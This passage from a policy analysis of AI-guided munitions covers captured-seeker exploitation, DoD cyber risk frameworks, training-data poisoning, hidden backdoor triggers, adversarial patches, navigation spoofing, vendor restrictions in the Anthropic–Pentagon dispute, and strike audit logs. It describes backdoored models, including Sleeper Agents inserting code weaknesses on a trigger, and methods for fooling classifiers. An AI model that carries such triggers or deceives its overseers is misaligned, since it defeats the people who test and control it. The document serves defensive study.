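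An attacker who has the weights can search faster for deceptive pictures, because the calculus used to train a network can also show how each point in a picture affects the score. An approximate copy may be enough to prepare such pictures, and in the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, approximate copies took far fewer measurements than exact ones. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered the structure of networks from a processor's magnetic emissions and used it in attacks that also worked on the originals. Against this kind of loss, preventing a captured seeker from running is at least as important as hiding its weights.

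The captor may also learn about the training data, most simply from the list of labels. If an output is named after a radar he believed was secret, he knows American intelligence has pictures of it. He can also test whether a particular picture was probably in the training set, because networks tend to give slightly more confident answers on pictures they were trained on. This evidence is statistical and often weak for a single picture, but it could still help him work out which of his bases the Americans had photographed.

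### Whether retraining limits the loss

Developers can replace a neural network much faster than a radar or an engine. If a munition gets new weights every 30 days and a captor needs 45 days to extract them, any exact copy the captor makes will be out of date and therefore less valuable.

A model's blind spots can survive retraining, because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes when they learn from similar data. If engineers add 5,000 new pictures to the original 100,000 and train again, nearly every weight may change while the model still associates tanks with mud. What the captor learned about the old version would then mostly apply to the new one. To remove the weakness, the engineers have to know about it and correct the data, for example by adding pictures of tanks on concrete and buses on mud.

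Each new version also needs new evidence of safety. Repeating 3,000 trials every month adds up to 36,000 a year, but without them the service would be sending out a network that nobody has properly tested. Instruction 5000.83 adds a security reassessment for every engineering modification, which would presumably include retraining. Munitions in sealed crates are hard to update, and an attacker can try to use any route for delivering new weights. Retraining therefore works best as a response to a known loss. If the service learns that the enemy has an intact seeker, it can look for the weaknesses the enemy is likely to find and fix those first.

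### How much protection a cheap drone deserves

In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. The anti-tamper directive has no exemption for cheap weapons, but its tests of cost-effectiveness and consequence could allow lighter protection.

A budget of $5 million buys 10,000 drones at $500 each. If a tamper-detecting cover and backup battery add $200 to each drone, the same budget buys about 7,140, which is a large loss for a force that depends on having many drones.

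Numbers also weaken the protection itself. Suppose 5% of the 7,140 drones come down intact, which gives the enemy 357 of them, and suppose the sensors on each have a 1% chance of failing, perhaps because the backup battery is flat. The chance that at least one captured drone has failed sensors is

1 − 0.99³⁵⁷ ≈ 97%

Because every drone carries the same network, a failure of the protection on one drone may be enough to expose the network used by all of them. Giving each drone its own encryption key stops a captor from using one drone's key to unlock the others, but it does not remove this risk. A missile that costs $2 million and rarely lands intact is a better candidate than a drone for the full set of tamper sensors.

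Secure boot, encrypted weights and a key that crews load before launch are still worth having on cheap drones, since the processor often supports them already and the extra cost is mostly in engineering and key management. The most effective further measure is to keep valuable information off the drone. A service can give the drone a small network with a few general labels, and keep its best network and the names of secret radars for weapons it seldom loses. But a smaller network may mistake more buses for tanks, so the programme has to weigh protecting secrets against the added risk to civilians.

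## Cybersecurity: attacks on the model, its data and its updates

An enemy can interfere with a munition without capturing it, by inserting images into its training data, altering an update on its way to the depot, transmitting false satellite signals or painting a pattern on a roof to mislead its image recognition. Directive 3000.09 leaves the detailed rules on such attacks to Instruction 8500.01, the department's general cybersecurity policy.

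The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8500.01* (2014) applies to all of the department's information technology. That includes computers on weapons, although some of them follow slightly different procedures, according to InformationWeek's *Defense Department Adopts NIST Security Standards*.

### How a weapon gets authority to operate

A companion document, Instruction 8510.01, sets out the procedure, which the department calls the Risk Management Framework. After some preparation, the programme office for the munition would go through these steps:

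1. **Categorise.** Engineers rate the harm that would follow if someone read the munition's data (confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or stopped it from working (availability). Integrity would rate high, because an altered network could attack a bus.
2. **Select controls.** The three ratings lead to a standard list of controls, such as checking software signatures, limiting who may change the configuration, and hiring testers to break in. Engineers can add or drop controls if they record their reasons.
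3. **Implement and assess.** Engineers build the controls in, and assessors check that they work.
4. **Authorise.** A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. DAU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, from the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the possible decisions as authority to operate, authority with conditions, interim authority for testing, and denial.
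5. **Monitor.** The programme watches for new weaknesses and reviews the controls at least once a year.

An authority to operate is an official's decision to accept risk and does not certify that nobody can hack the weapon. If engineers cannot fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can still authorise the weapon by justifying the decision in a plan for dealing with the flaw.

### The replacement announced in 2025

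In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cyber Security Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to be faster and involve less paperwork. Katie Arrington, then acting as chief information officer, called it "a cultural shift" in the announcement. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, divides the work into five phases.

| Phase | Steps of the older framework | Main activity |
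|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | Choose requirements for function, security and survival under cyber attack |
| Build | Implement | Build the requirements into the system |
| Test | Assess | Find and fix weaknesses, with break-in tests for high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorise | Review the risk, check the critical controls and connect the system |
| Operations | Monitor | Watch automated dashboards and disconnect a system if the risk is too high |

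The new phases keep all of the older framework's steps. Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, similarly argues that the key to the construct was already present in the civilian guidance behind that framework. The main change is the emphasis on automation and constant monitoring. This suits servers on the department's network better than munitions, since a munition in storage sends no monitoring data and a watch officer cannot disconnect one in flight. For weapons, the construct should help most with the computers on which engineers train neural networks and prepare updates.

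Little public evidence shows how far the department has put the construct into practice. Two months after the announcement, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Pentagon information centre, still listed Instruction 8500.01. A web page of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, refers AI projects to Instruction 8510.01. The department has not published how many weapons have been through the five phases, so a programme office probably still works largely by the older steps.

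### Special guidance for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the older risk management framework to AI. It divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", the hardware and software that run the model. A weapon that uses AI must go through the full procedure. Its developers should also consult the security guide for control systems, a category in which the department also includes utilities and medical systems.

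The model does not need its own authority to operate. It goes through a shorter assessment, and the results go into the weapon's file along with the model's source, training background and test results. Adding a model to an approved weapon typically requires no new authorisation, though the authorising official has the final say. This process makes monthly retraining practical. But a new network may change the munition's behaviour more than any other update, and it can be added after only the shorter assessment.

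Authorising officials are also "not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. A secure network that often mislabels buses could therefore pass authorisation, so the safety process has to catch such errors.

The guide matches threats to controls, using a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. The controls for training fit the threats fairly well. For deployed systems, the department lists 23 threats, including "evasion", which means misleading a model with specially prepared inputs. It assigns all 23 the same general controls, which are configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. None of these prevents physical forms of evasion, such as painting a roof to mislead a camera. Elsewhere, the department calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, which address evasion better.

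The guide is advisory and lets each part of the department choose which controls are appropriate. Some controls clearly need tailoring. For example, a limit on failed log-ins makes sense for a server but not for a neural network inside a seeker, because nobody logs in to it.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone changes what a network learns from. The Department of Defense distinguishes between adding new data, altering existing pictures or labels, and corrupting the training process. The last two require access to the training computers, or to a person who has that access. Ordinary security measures such as passwords and access logs make intrusion harder, and comparing each file with a stored digest reveals later changes.

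An attacker may be able to add data to a training set without breaking into any system. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) demonstrated this for image datasets. Many large image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains had expired. By buying expired domains, an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60.

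An attacker may need only a small number of poisoned examples to corrupt a model. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a huge training set makes a few poisoned examples harmless.

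Manual inspection helps only a little. Suppose an attacker slips 100 pictures into the munition's 100,000, and an inspector looks at 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that the inspector sees none of the poisoned pictures is about

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An inspector who does see one may not recognise it, especially if its label is correct.

Provenance checks record where each picture came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. They can expose an unknown supplier or a swapped file, but they are weaker against an enemy who controls the scene in front of the camera. For example, an enemy could keep stripes on all its tanks whenever American satellites pass over in peacetime, then remove them when war begins. A network trained on those pictures may learn to rely on the stripes, even though every picture is genuine, correctly labelled and from a trusted source. The best protection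 is to add pictures the enemy did not stage, such as pictures of captured or purchased tanks on an American range.

Honest labelling mistakes can do similar damage. Access controls do not detect them, because the person who made the mistake had permission to edit the label. A second person can independently label a sample of the data, which catches careless errors but not a mistake that both people make.

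### Hidden triggers in a pretrained model

Developers often begin with a public network already trained on millions of general pictures, then train it further on their own pictures. Whoever made the public network could have hidden a backdoor in it. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular mark appears in a picture.

In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a backdoored network that read American traffic signs well but labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

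In the munition, the trigger might be an orange square on a turret that makes the model label a tank as a bus. The enemy could then protect its tanks by painting the square on them. Even 3,000 trials without an error would not reveal the trigger if no test vehicle had an orange square.

Scanners can find malicious code in a model file. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with harmful code that could run when someone loaded the file. But these scanners can't detect a trigger hidden in the model's weights, because the weights look like ordinary numbers.

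The tailoring guide also calls for a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. If this inventory lists the original model and its version, a programme office that learns the model is compromised can quickly find the weapons that contain it. The inventory can't be used to detect the compromise itself.

Testing may be unable to find the trigger at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger so well that testers who only submit inputs cannot feasibly find a single case where the altered model differs from the original. The proof applies to exact digital inputs. A painted trigger has to survive dust, shadows and camera noise, so real triggers on vehicles may be cruder and easier to find. Still, a programme can't treat a passed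 test as proof that a borrowed model has no trigger. Training from random weights removes the dependence on the original supplier but requires far more pictures.

### Suppliers and altered updates

The munition accepts a new neural network only if the file has a valid digital signature. This check stops an attacker who changes the file on a technician's laptop at the depot. An attacker inside the supplier's systems can get past it, because the supplier may sign the altered file without noticing.

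In 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into software made by the American company SolarWinds while the company was assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the software and sent it out, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signatures were valid and correctly identified the sender.

A signature is more useful if the government holds the key and signs the exact file that passed its trials. The munition then rejects any version of the network that an intruder changed after the trials. If the intruder changed it before the trials, the signature protects the altered version, and the programme depends on the trials to find the change. The tailoring guide also suggests dual authorisation, where two people must approve a change. This helps against one bribed employee, but not if both people approve a file they cannot interpret.

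An attacker can also exploit old versions of the network. Suppose the department discovers that the munition often misses tanks under a certain net, and retrains the network. The earlier version still has a valid signature, so an attacker with access to the depot could reinstall it. A counter inside the munition can block any version older than the current one. But if the latest update proves faulty, the crew can't return to the old network until engineers sign it again under a higher number, and a unit in combat may not have time to wait.

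### False signals and lost links

An attacker can deceive a weapon's sensors without access to its software. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small helicopter drone and made it descend. The drone used the open civilian signal. American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, although an enemy can still jam them.

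False satellite positions could defeat the munition's main operational limit, the boundary around the valley. The munition can compare satellite positions with its own motion sensors, but these drift, so the software has to allow for some disagreement. Suppose it corrects the motion sensors from the satellite signal every minute and raises an alarm only if the two differ by more than 10 metres. An attacker who shifts the false position by 8 metres a minute triggers no alarm, and after half an hour the munition is 240 metres from its calculated position. That could be enough to make the software treat a village outside the boundary as inside it. Matching the ground below with stored pictures, as the Russian V2U does, would usually expose the error.

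Encryption can prevent an enemy from sending the munition false commands but not from jamming real ones, so designers have to decide what the munition does when it loses its link. Disarming is the safest choice for civilians, but then a cheap jammer can stop every munition in the area. Continuing the attack preserves military value but removes the operator's last chance to call it off. If the munition flies home instead, an enemy who learns the route can jam the link and wait for it along the way.

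A compromise is to let the munition finish an attack that an operator has already approved, but forbid it from choosing a new target. Otherwise, it flies to an empty area, disarms and erases its key. This prevents a jammer from causing a new attack, but it also gives up many targets, and commanders who face constant jamming will want wider permission.

### Physical patterns that fool a classifier

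An attacker who has the network, or one like it, can use a computer to design a misleading pattern. The program begins with random colours and adjusts them to make this average as large as possible:

[S(x₁, δ) + S(x₂, δ) + … + S(xₘ, δ)] ÷ m

Here δ is the pattern, the x's are m simulated views of a bus from different distances, angles and lighting conditions, and S is the network's score for "tank" when the pattern is on the roof. Averaging over many views gives the pattern a chance of working when the attacker prints it and puts it on a real bus. Signatures, passwords and scanners don't stop this attack, because the weapon's software is still what the developer approved.

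In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues tested the method by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in all pictures from stationary tests and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

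Commercial products have proved harder to fool. In a 2025 paper, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign-reading systems of production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but they transferred poorly to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that such a system keeps a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it, so hiding the sign in a few frames has no effect.

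A munition could also check several frames before attacking. Suppose it attacks only if the network reports "tank" in at least 8 of 10 frames, and that the frames are independent. A pattern that makes the network label a bus as a "tank" in 30% of frames then causes an attack only about 0.2% of the time, while one that works in 84.8% of frames still succeeds about 82% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the rule protects less than this calculation suggests.

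The same rule makes it easier to hide a real tank. If the network would otherwise recognise the tank in every frame, a pattern that hides it in 30% of frames prevents the attack about 62% of the time.

Soldiers may not need a computer-designed pattern to evade an AI detector. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. This was an informal trial of one system several years ago, but it shows how far people can depart from the training data without knowing anything about the network.

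Combining different types of sensor makes deception harder but does not rule out an attack that fools them all at once. Ordinary paint on a bus roof does little to imitate the heat of a tank's engine, so a thermal camera could expose a disguise that fools a daylight camera. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Yulong Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes objects designed to go undetected by both a camera and a laser scanner. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the driving software tested, and trials with a 3D-printed object and real sensors confirmed the effect.

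The remaining defence is adversarial testing, in which testers attack the weapon before an enemy does. Engineers can then add the attacks that succeed to the training data. The testers have to adapt their attacks to each new safeguard. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Whether a test team can fool the munition in two weeks depends heavily on the team's skill, and an enemy may have two years to try.

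### Code that AI helps to write

AI-generated code can also introduce weaknesses into the conventional software around the network, such as the program that checks the boundary. On 8 September 2026 an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect across the department. It encourages AI-assisted programming but treats generated code as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions.

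These rules are sensible because a coding model can also have a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Reviewers can still find the weaknesses by reading the finished code, but a model can produce code much faster than a person can check it carefully.

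The instruction also requires AI tools that developers use for the department's proprietary software to comply with the tailoring guide, have formal approval and allow officials to audit their use, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Suppliers must guarantee that they will not use government data or prompts to train outside models.

Projects must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". This clearly covers a coding assistant. It is less clear whether it covers the 100,000 pictures that developers use to train the munition's network, because training a component may not count as generating or testing software. The stated purpose, tracing "AI-driven components", suggests that it does. A programme office that wants a record of the training pictures should still require one in the contract.

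### Whether a vendor is an unauthorised party

Directive 3000.09 requires protection against "unauthorized parties" but does not say whether a weapon's own supplier can become one. The White House addressed suppliers directly in its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, with a clause that limits what a company is able to do, whatever its intentions. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

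Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products.

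Engineers can meet much of the vendor clause by running the model on government hardware and letting only the government sign updates. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. But moving the model does not remove restrictions that the vendor trained into it, so it may still refuse certain tasks.

Restrictions of this kind led to the dispute between the department and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The department began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged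 each designation in a separate court.

The government argued that it could not rely on the product. According to Lawfare, it feared that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting the company's private view of morality, could endanger troops and civilians. At a hearing in May, two judges raised the department's concern that Claude is opaque. One of them, Gregory Katsas, added that the model the department would need in three months would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Confidence in the present version would therefore not resolve the department's concern.

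Anthropic replied that its restrictions were open and that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign actors. It called the designation retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also argued the department could simply decline to buy an unsuitable model. The company also argued that the department contradicted itself by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes.

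The two courts reached different results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim" and found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

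On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The relevant law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product. The majority read that word broadly, to include restrictions that a vendor builds in openly and for good motives. On this reading, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

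On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. No decision was publicly known by early December.

The majority's approach resembles the vendor clause in NSPM-11, since both depend on a vendor's power over the product. Its weakness, as Anthropic argues, is that it could apply to nearly every contractor, because anyone who trains a model shapes what it will do. Henderson's distinction between open and secret restrictions is easier to apply in engineering. A buyer can write an open restriction into the specification, test it and, if necessary, reject the product, whereas a secret one resembles a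 hidden trigger. But a vendor's openness about two restrictions does not prove that there are no others, and no current test can rule out secret restrictions in any vendor's model. Whichever reading prevails, a programme office has good reason to hold the weights and the signing key itself and to keep a second supplier ready.

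## Records for audit and investigation

Suppose the munition has dived on the bus and killed its passengers. An investigator may never learn why the network gave the bus a high score for "tank", but can still establish that it did, which image and software version produced the score, and who then pressed "confirm". This is what "auditable" adds to "explainable" in Directive 3000.09. Auditability is easier to engineer than explainability, because a network's inputs and outputs can be recorded in full even if nobody understands how it works. The main difficulty is organisational, because someone has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

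### Records of development and records of use

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. For a weapon, different people create the design, testing and operation records, often years apart.

The development record covers the data sources, labels, model versions and test results. A US checklist for responsible AI, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, prompts developers to document the data's provenance, including why it was collected. It also suggests a matrix that links each model version to its test results.

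The record of use covers the sensor inputs, the model's outputs and confidence, the operator's actions, the timing and the software version. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) gives a similar list for AI systems in general and adds the effects of the system's actions. For the munition, that would mean pictures of the road after the strike.

The investigator of the bus strike needs both records. The record of use shows that the network gave a clear picture of a bus a score of 0.93 for "tank". The development record shows that nearly every tank in the training pictures stood on mud, and that nobody had tested the network with buses on muddy roads. The second finding matters more for the future because every other munition with that network has the same flaw.

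The munition logs a digest of the weights at start-up, which connects the two records. If the digest matches an approved version, the investigator can look up that version's data and tests; otherwise, she has to consider whether an update was tampered with. A programme that retrains every month has to keep every version still in service, along with the data used to produce it. A set of 100,000 uncompressed colour images of 640 by 640 pixels takes up about 123 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

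US rules are clearer about records of development than about records of use. The directive applies the word "auditable" to "technologies and data sources", which suggests that it means development records. The Department of Defense's director of operational testing must set standards for collecting data after fielding, but the related testing provisions are mainly for checking that later changes have not weakened safety features. The directive does not list what a weapon must record during an engagement or how long the records must be kept. Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), an instruction for a large part of the Air Force, repeats the "Traceable" principle almost word for word. Units there still have the duty, but the principle is no more specific about engagements.

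Record-keeping requirements also have a gap at the start of a model's life. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) calls for monitoring and telemetry in the department's software, but exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Teams often collect training images before then, when it is easiest to record their source. The record-keeping and incident-repository provisions of a Senate bill could narrow this gap if Congress passes them.

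### A minimum log for one strike

Suppose the munition uses its network to search for tanks and also carries a list of parked vehicles that intelligence staff have identified from satellite pictures. It proposes targets from either source to an operator, who sees live video and can confirm the target, reject it or select another vehicle. Twenty minutes after launch, the munition hits a bus. The log should let an investigator distinguish at least four possible causes.

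| Cause | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Abnormal readings, such as a camera stuck at maximum exposure, and frames in which nobody could recognise a bus |
| Misclassification | Normal readings, a clear picture of a bus and a high score for "tank" |
| Wrong target list | A proposal that cites an entry on the list, and an entry that describes the bus as a tank |
| Operator's error | A correct proposal to attack a real tank, then a command that selects the bus beside it |

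The following entries would be enough to do this. The sizes are estimates for one 20-minute flight, with a camera running at 30 frames a second.

| Entry | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up record | Serial number, software version, digest of the weights, attack threshold, full target list | 10 kilobytes |
| Sensor status, ten times a second | Time, position, height, camera exposure and temperature, dropped frames, quality of the navigation signal (100 bytes each time) | 1.2 megabytes |
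| Network outputs for every frame | Place in the picture and three scores for up to five vehicles (32 bytes per vehicle) | 5.8 megabytes |
| Proposals, commands and operator actions | The reason for each proposal, what the operator's screen displayed, every button press, all with times | 50 kilobytes |
| Exact copies of the ten frames behind the proposal | Every point in the picture, uncompressed | 12.3 megabytes |

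The log is about 7 megabytes without pictures and about 19 megabytes with the ten frames. Video of the whole flight would add 300 megabytes if compressed to 2 megabits a second, or 44 gigabytes if uncompressed.

The ten frames are worth the space because without them the investigator could not tell whether the network misclassified a visible bus or dust on the lens hid it. A dirty lens may not produce an abnormal reading. Compressed video would usually show which happened, but compression slightly changes the pixel values, which can change the network's scores. With the exact frames and the archived weights, she can rerun the network and check that it gives 0.93. A clearly different score would suggest that someone had altered the log, that the munition was running other weights, or that its processor was faulty.

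Causes can also combine, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when crews fired on friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified. Some facts are also missing from any log. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives a sample log for a small drone, where each line has a time, a component and a link to the message that caused it. The pilot's thought "I want to go left" comes before the command, but no technical system can record it. Similarly, the munition's log might show that the operator pressed "confirm" after 1.8 seconds with the bus on the screen, but it would not show whether he looked at the bus, so the investigator would have to interview him.

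*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) sets out a draft standard for such a recorder, though for social robots and not for weapons. The design is modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does, which is a good rule for weapons too. However, the draft makes nearly all the useful contents optional, including sensor readings, camera frames, the robot's decisions and its version number. A standard for weapons would have to make them compulsory.

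### Making the log hard to falsify

An investigator also has to know that nobody has edited the log. The draft by Winfield and colleagues gives each record a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. The checksum catches accidental damage but not a deliberate change, since anyone who edits the record can compute a new checksum.

A hash chain makes editing harder. The recorder computes a digest of each record together with the digest before it:

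hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes record 500 from "bus" to "tank", its digest and every later one no longer match. Someone who holds the whole log could easily recompute those digests, so the recorder also signs the latest digest, say once a second, with a key that stays inside a protected chip. A 32-byte digest and a 64-byte signature every second add only about 115 kilobytes to the flight's log.

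A forger can still cut off the end of a chain, where the strike is recorded, and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The munition can prevent this by sending each signed digest to the control station, which then has proof that later records existed. A signature also doesn't prove that the data were true. The recorder will sign false satellite positions if an enemy feeds them to the munition.

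Clock accuracy matters because the order of events can determine who was at fault. Suppose the control station logged an "abort" command at 14:03:06.5 and the munition logged the start of its dive at 14:03:07.0. If the munition ignored a command that arrived in time, its software is at fault, but if its clock was a second fast, the dive began before the command. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 0.024 seconds in a 20-minute flight, so setting both clocks at launch is accurate enough. Over a month in storage, the same clock could drift by 52 seconds. In Winfield and colleagues' design, each record stores both the robot's time and the recorder's, so an investigator can measure the difference afterwards.

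### Keeping evidence from a captor

A munition usually destroys its log when it explodes. Crash-survivable recorders like those on airliners weigh several kilograms, which is more than some small munitions. If the munition lands intact, zeroisation may erase the log along with the cryptographic keys.

Engineers have a reason to erase the weapon's record, since a captor could use almost everything in it that an investigator wants. The target list shows which of the captor's vehicles American intelligence has found, and the flight path leads back to the launch site. The network's scores show which disguises worked, and the captor can get them without starting the seeker or extracting the weights.

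The munition could transmit its log before impact. *Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) similarly proposed that aircraft and spacecraft copy their records to nearby control towers or flight centres during flight. Sending the munition's 7 megabytes over 20 minutes requires only 47 kilobits a second. The exact frames are harder to send. Even if lossless compression halves the size of a frame, sending it over a link of 2 megabits a second takes about 2.5 seconds, during which the operator is waiting and a tank can move. Jamming can stop the transmission, and an enemy can use the signal to locate the munition.

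Another option is to encrypt the log so that the munition cannot decrypt it after the flight. Before launch, the crew loads a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The matching private key stays at headquarters. The munition generates a random key for the flight, encrypts each record with it, and stores a copy of that key encrypted with the public key. It erases the original random key when the flight ends. Zeroisation can then wipe the network's decryption key and leave the log in place, because a captor who reads the memory chip finds only encrypted data. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof onboard recorder that only adds entries, logging the time and source of every sensor reading and the drone's response to it. Such a recorder suits a drone that flies home. If a munition explodes or is captured, encryption keeps a captor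 from reading the log but does not help investigators recover it.

The third option is to keep only a summary, such as the final label and score, the reason for the proposal, a digest of the network's weights and the time of the confirmation. This fits into about a kilobyte, so the munition can send it several times over a poor link, and an enemy who captures it gains little. Investigators could use the summary to tell whether the target list or the label was wrong, but they could not tell whether a dirty lens had caused a wrong label, and they could not rerun the network.

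For a munition with an operator, the main log is probably best kept at the control station, which already receives the video and registers every button press. The munition would send its scores and sensor status over the same link and keep an encrypted copy on board in case someone recovers it. A fully autonomous munition that flies in radio silence cannot send this data, so its owner would have the start-up record, if the crew copied it before launch, and satellite pictures of the wreckage. The weapons with the least human supervision are therefore likely to leave the least evidence, unless commanders require a short transmission before each attack and accept the risk of detection.

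### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew and analysts had followed the car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. No public account attributes the mistake to AI, but the case shows both the value and the limits of a good sensor record in an investigation.

The military still had the drone video. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed it and reported in November that it showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before launch. The child was easy to miss in real time. He concluded that execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication had led to the strike, and that nobody had broken the law. In terms of the four causes, people misread the images from cameras that were working.

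But hours of the weapon's own video had not corrected the mistake at first. When the driver loaded containers into the car, analysts who expected explosives mistook the containers for them. The missing context came from security-camera footage that *New York Times* reporters obtained from the aid organisation where the driver worked, which showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after the reporters published their findings.

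### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That article relies heavily on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose report is still secret.

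The officials said the target list was wrong. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US military's main intelligence database still classified it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database targeting staff used, so the people choosing targets could not see the record. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

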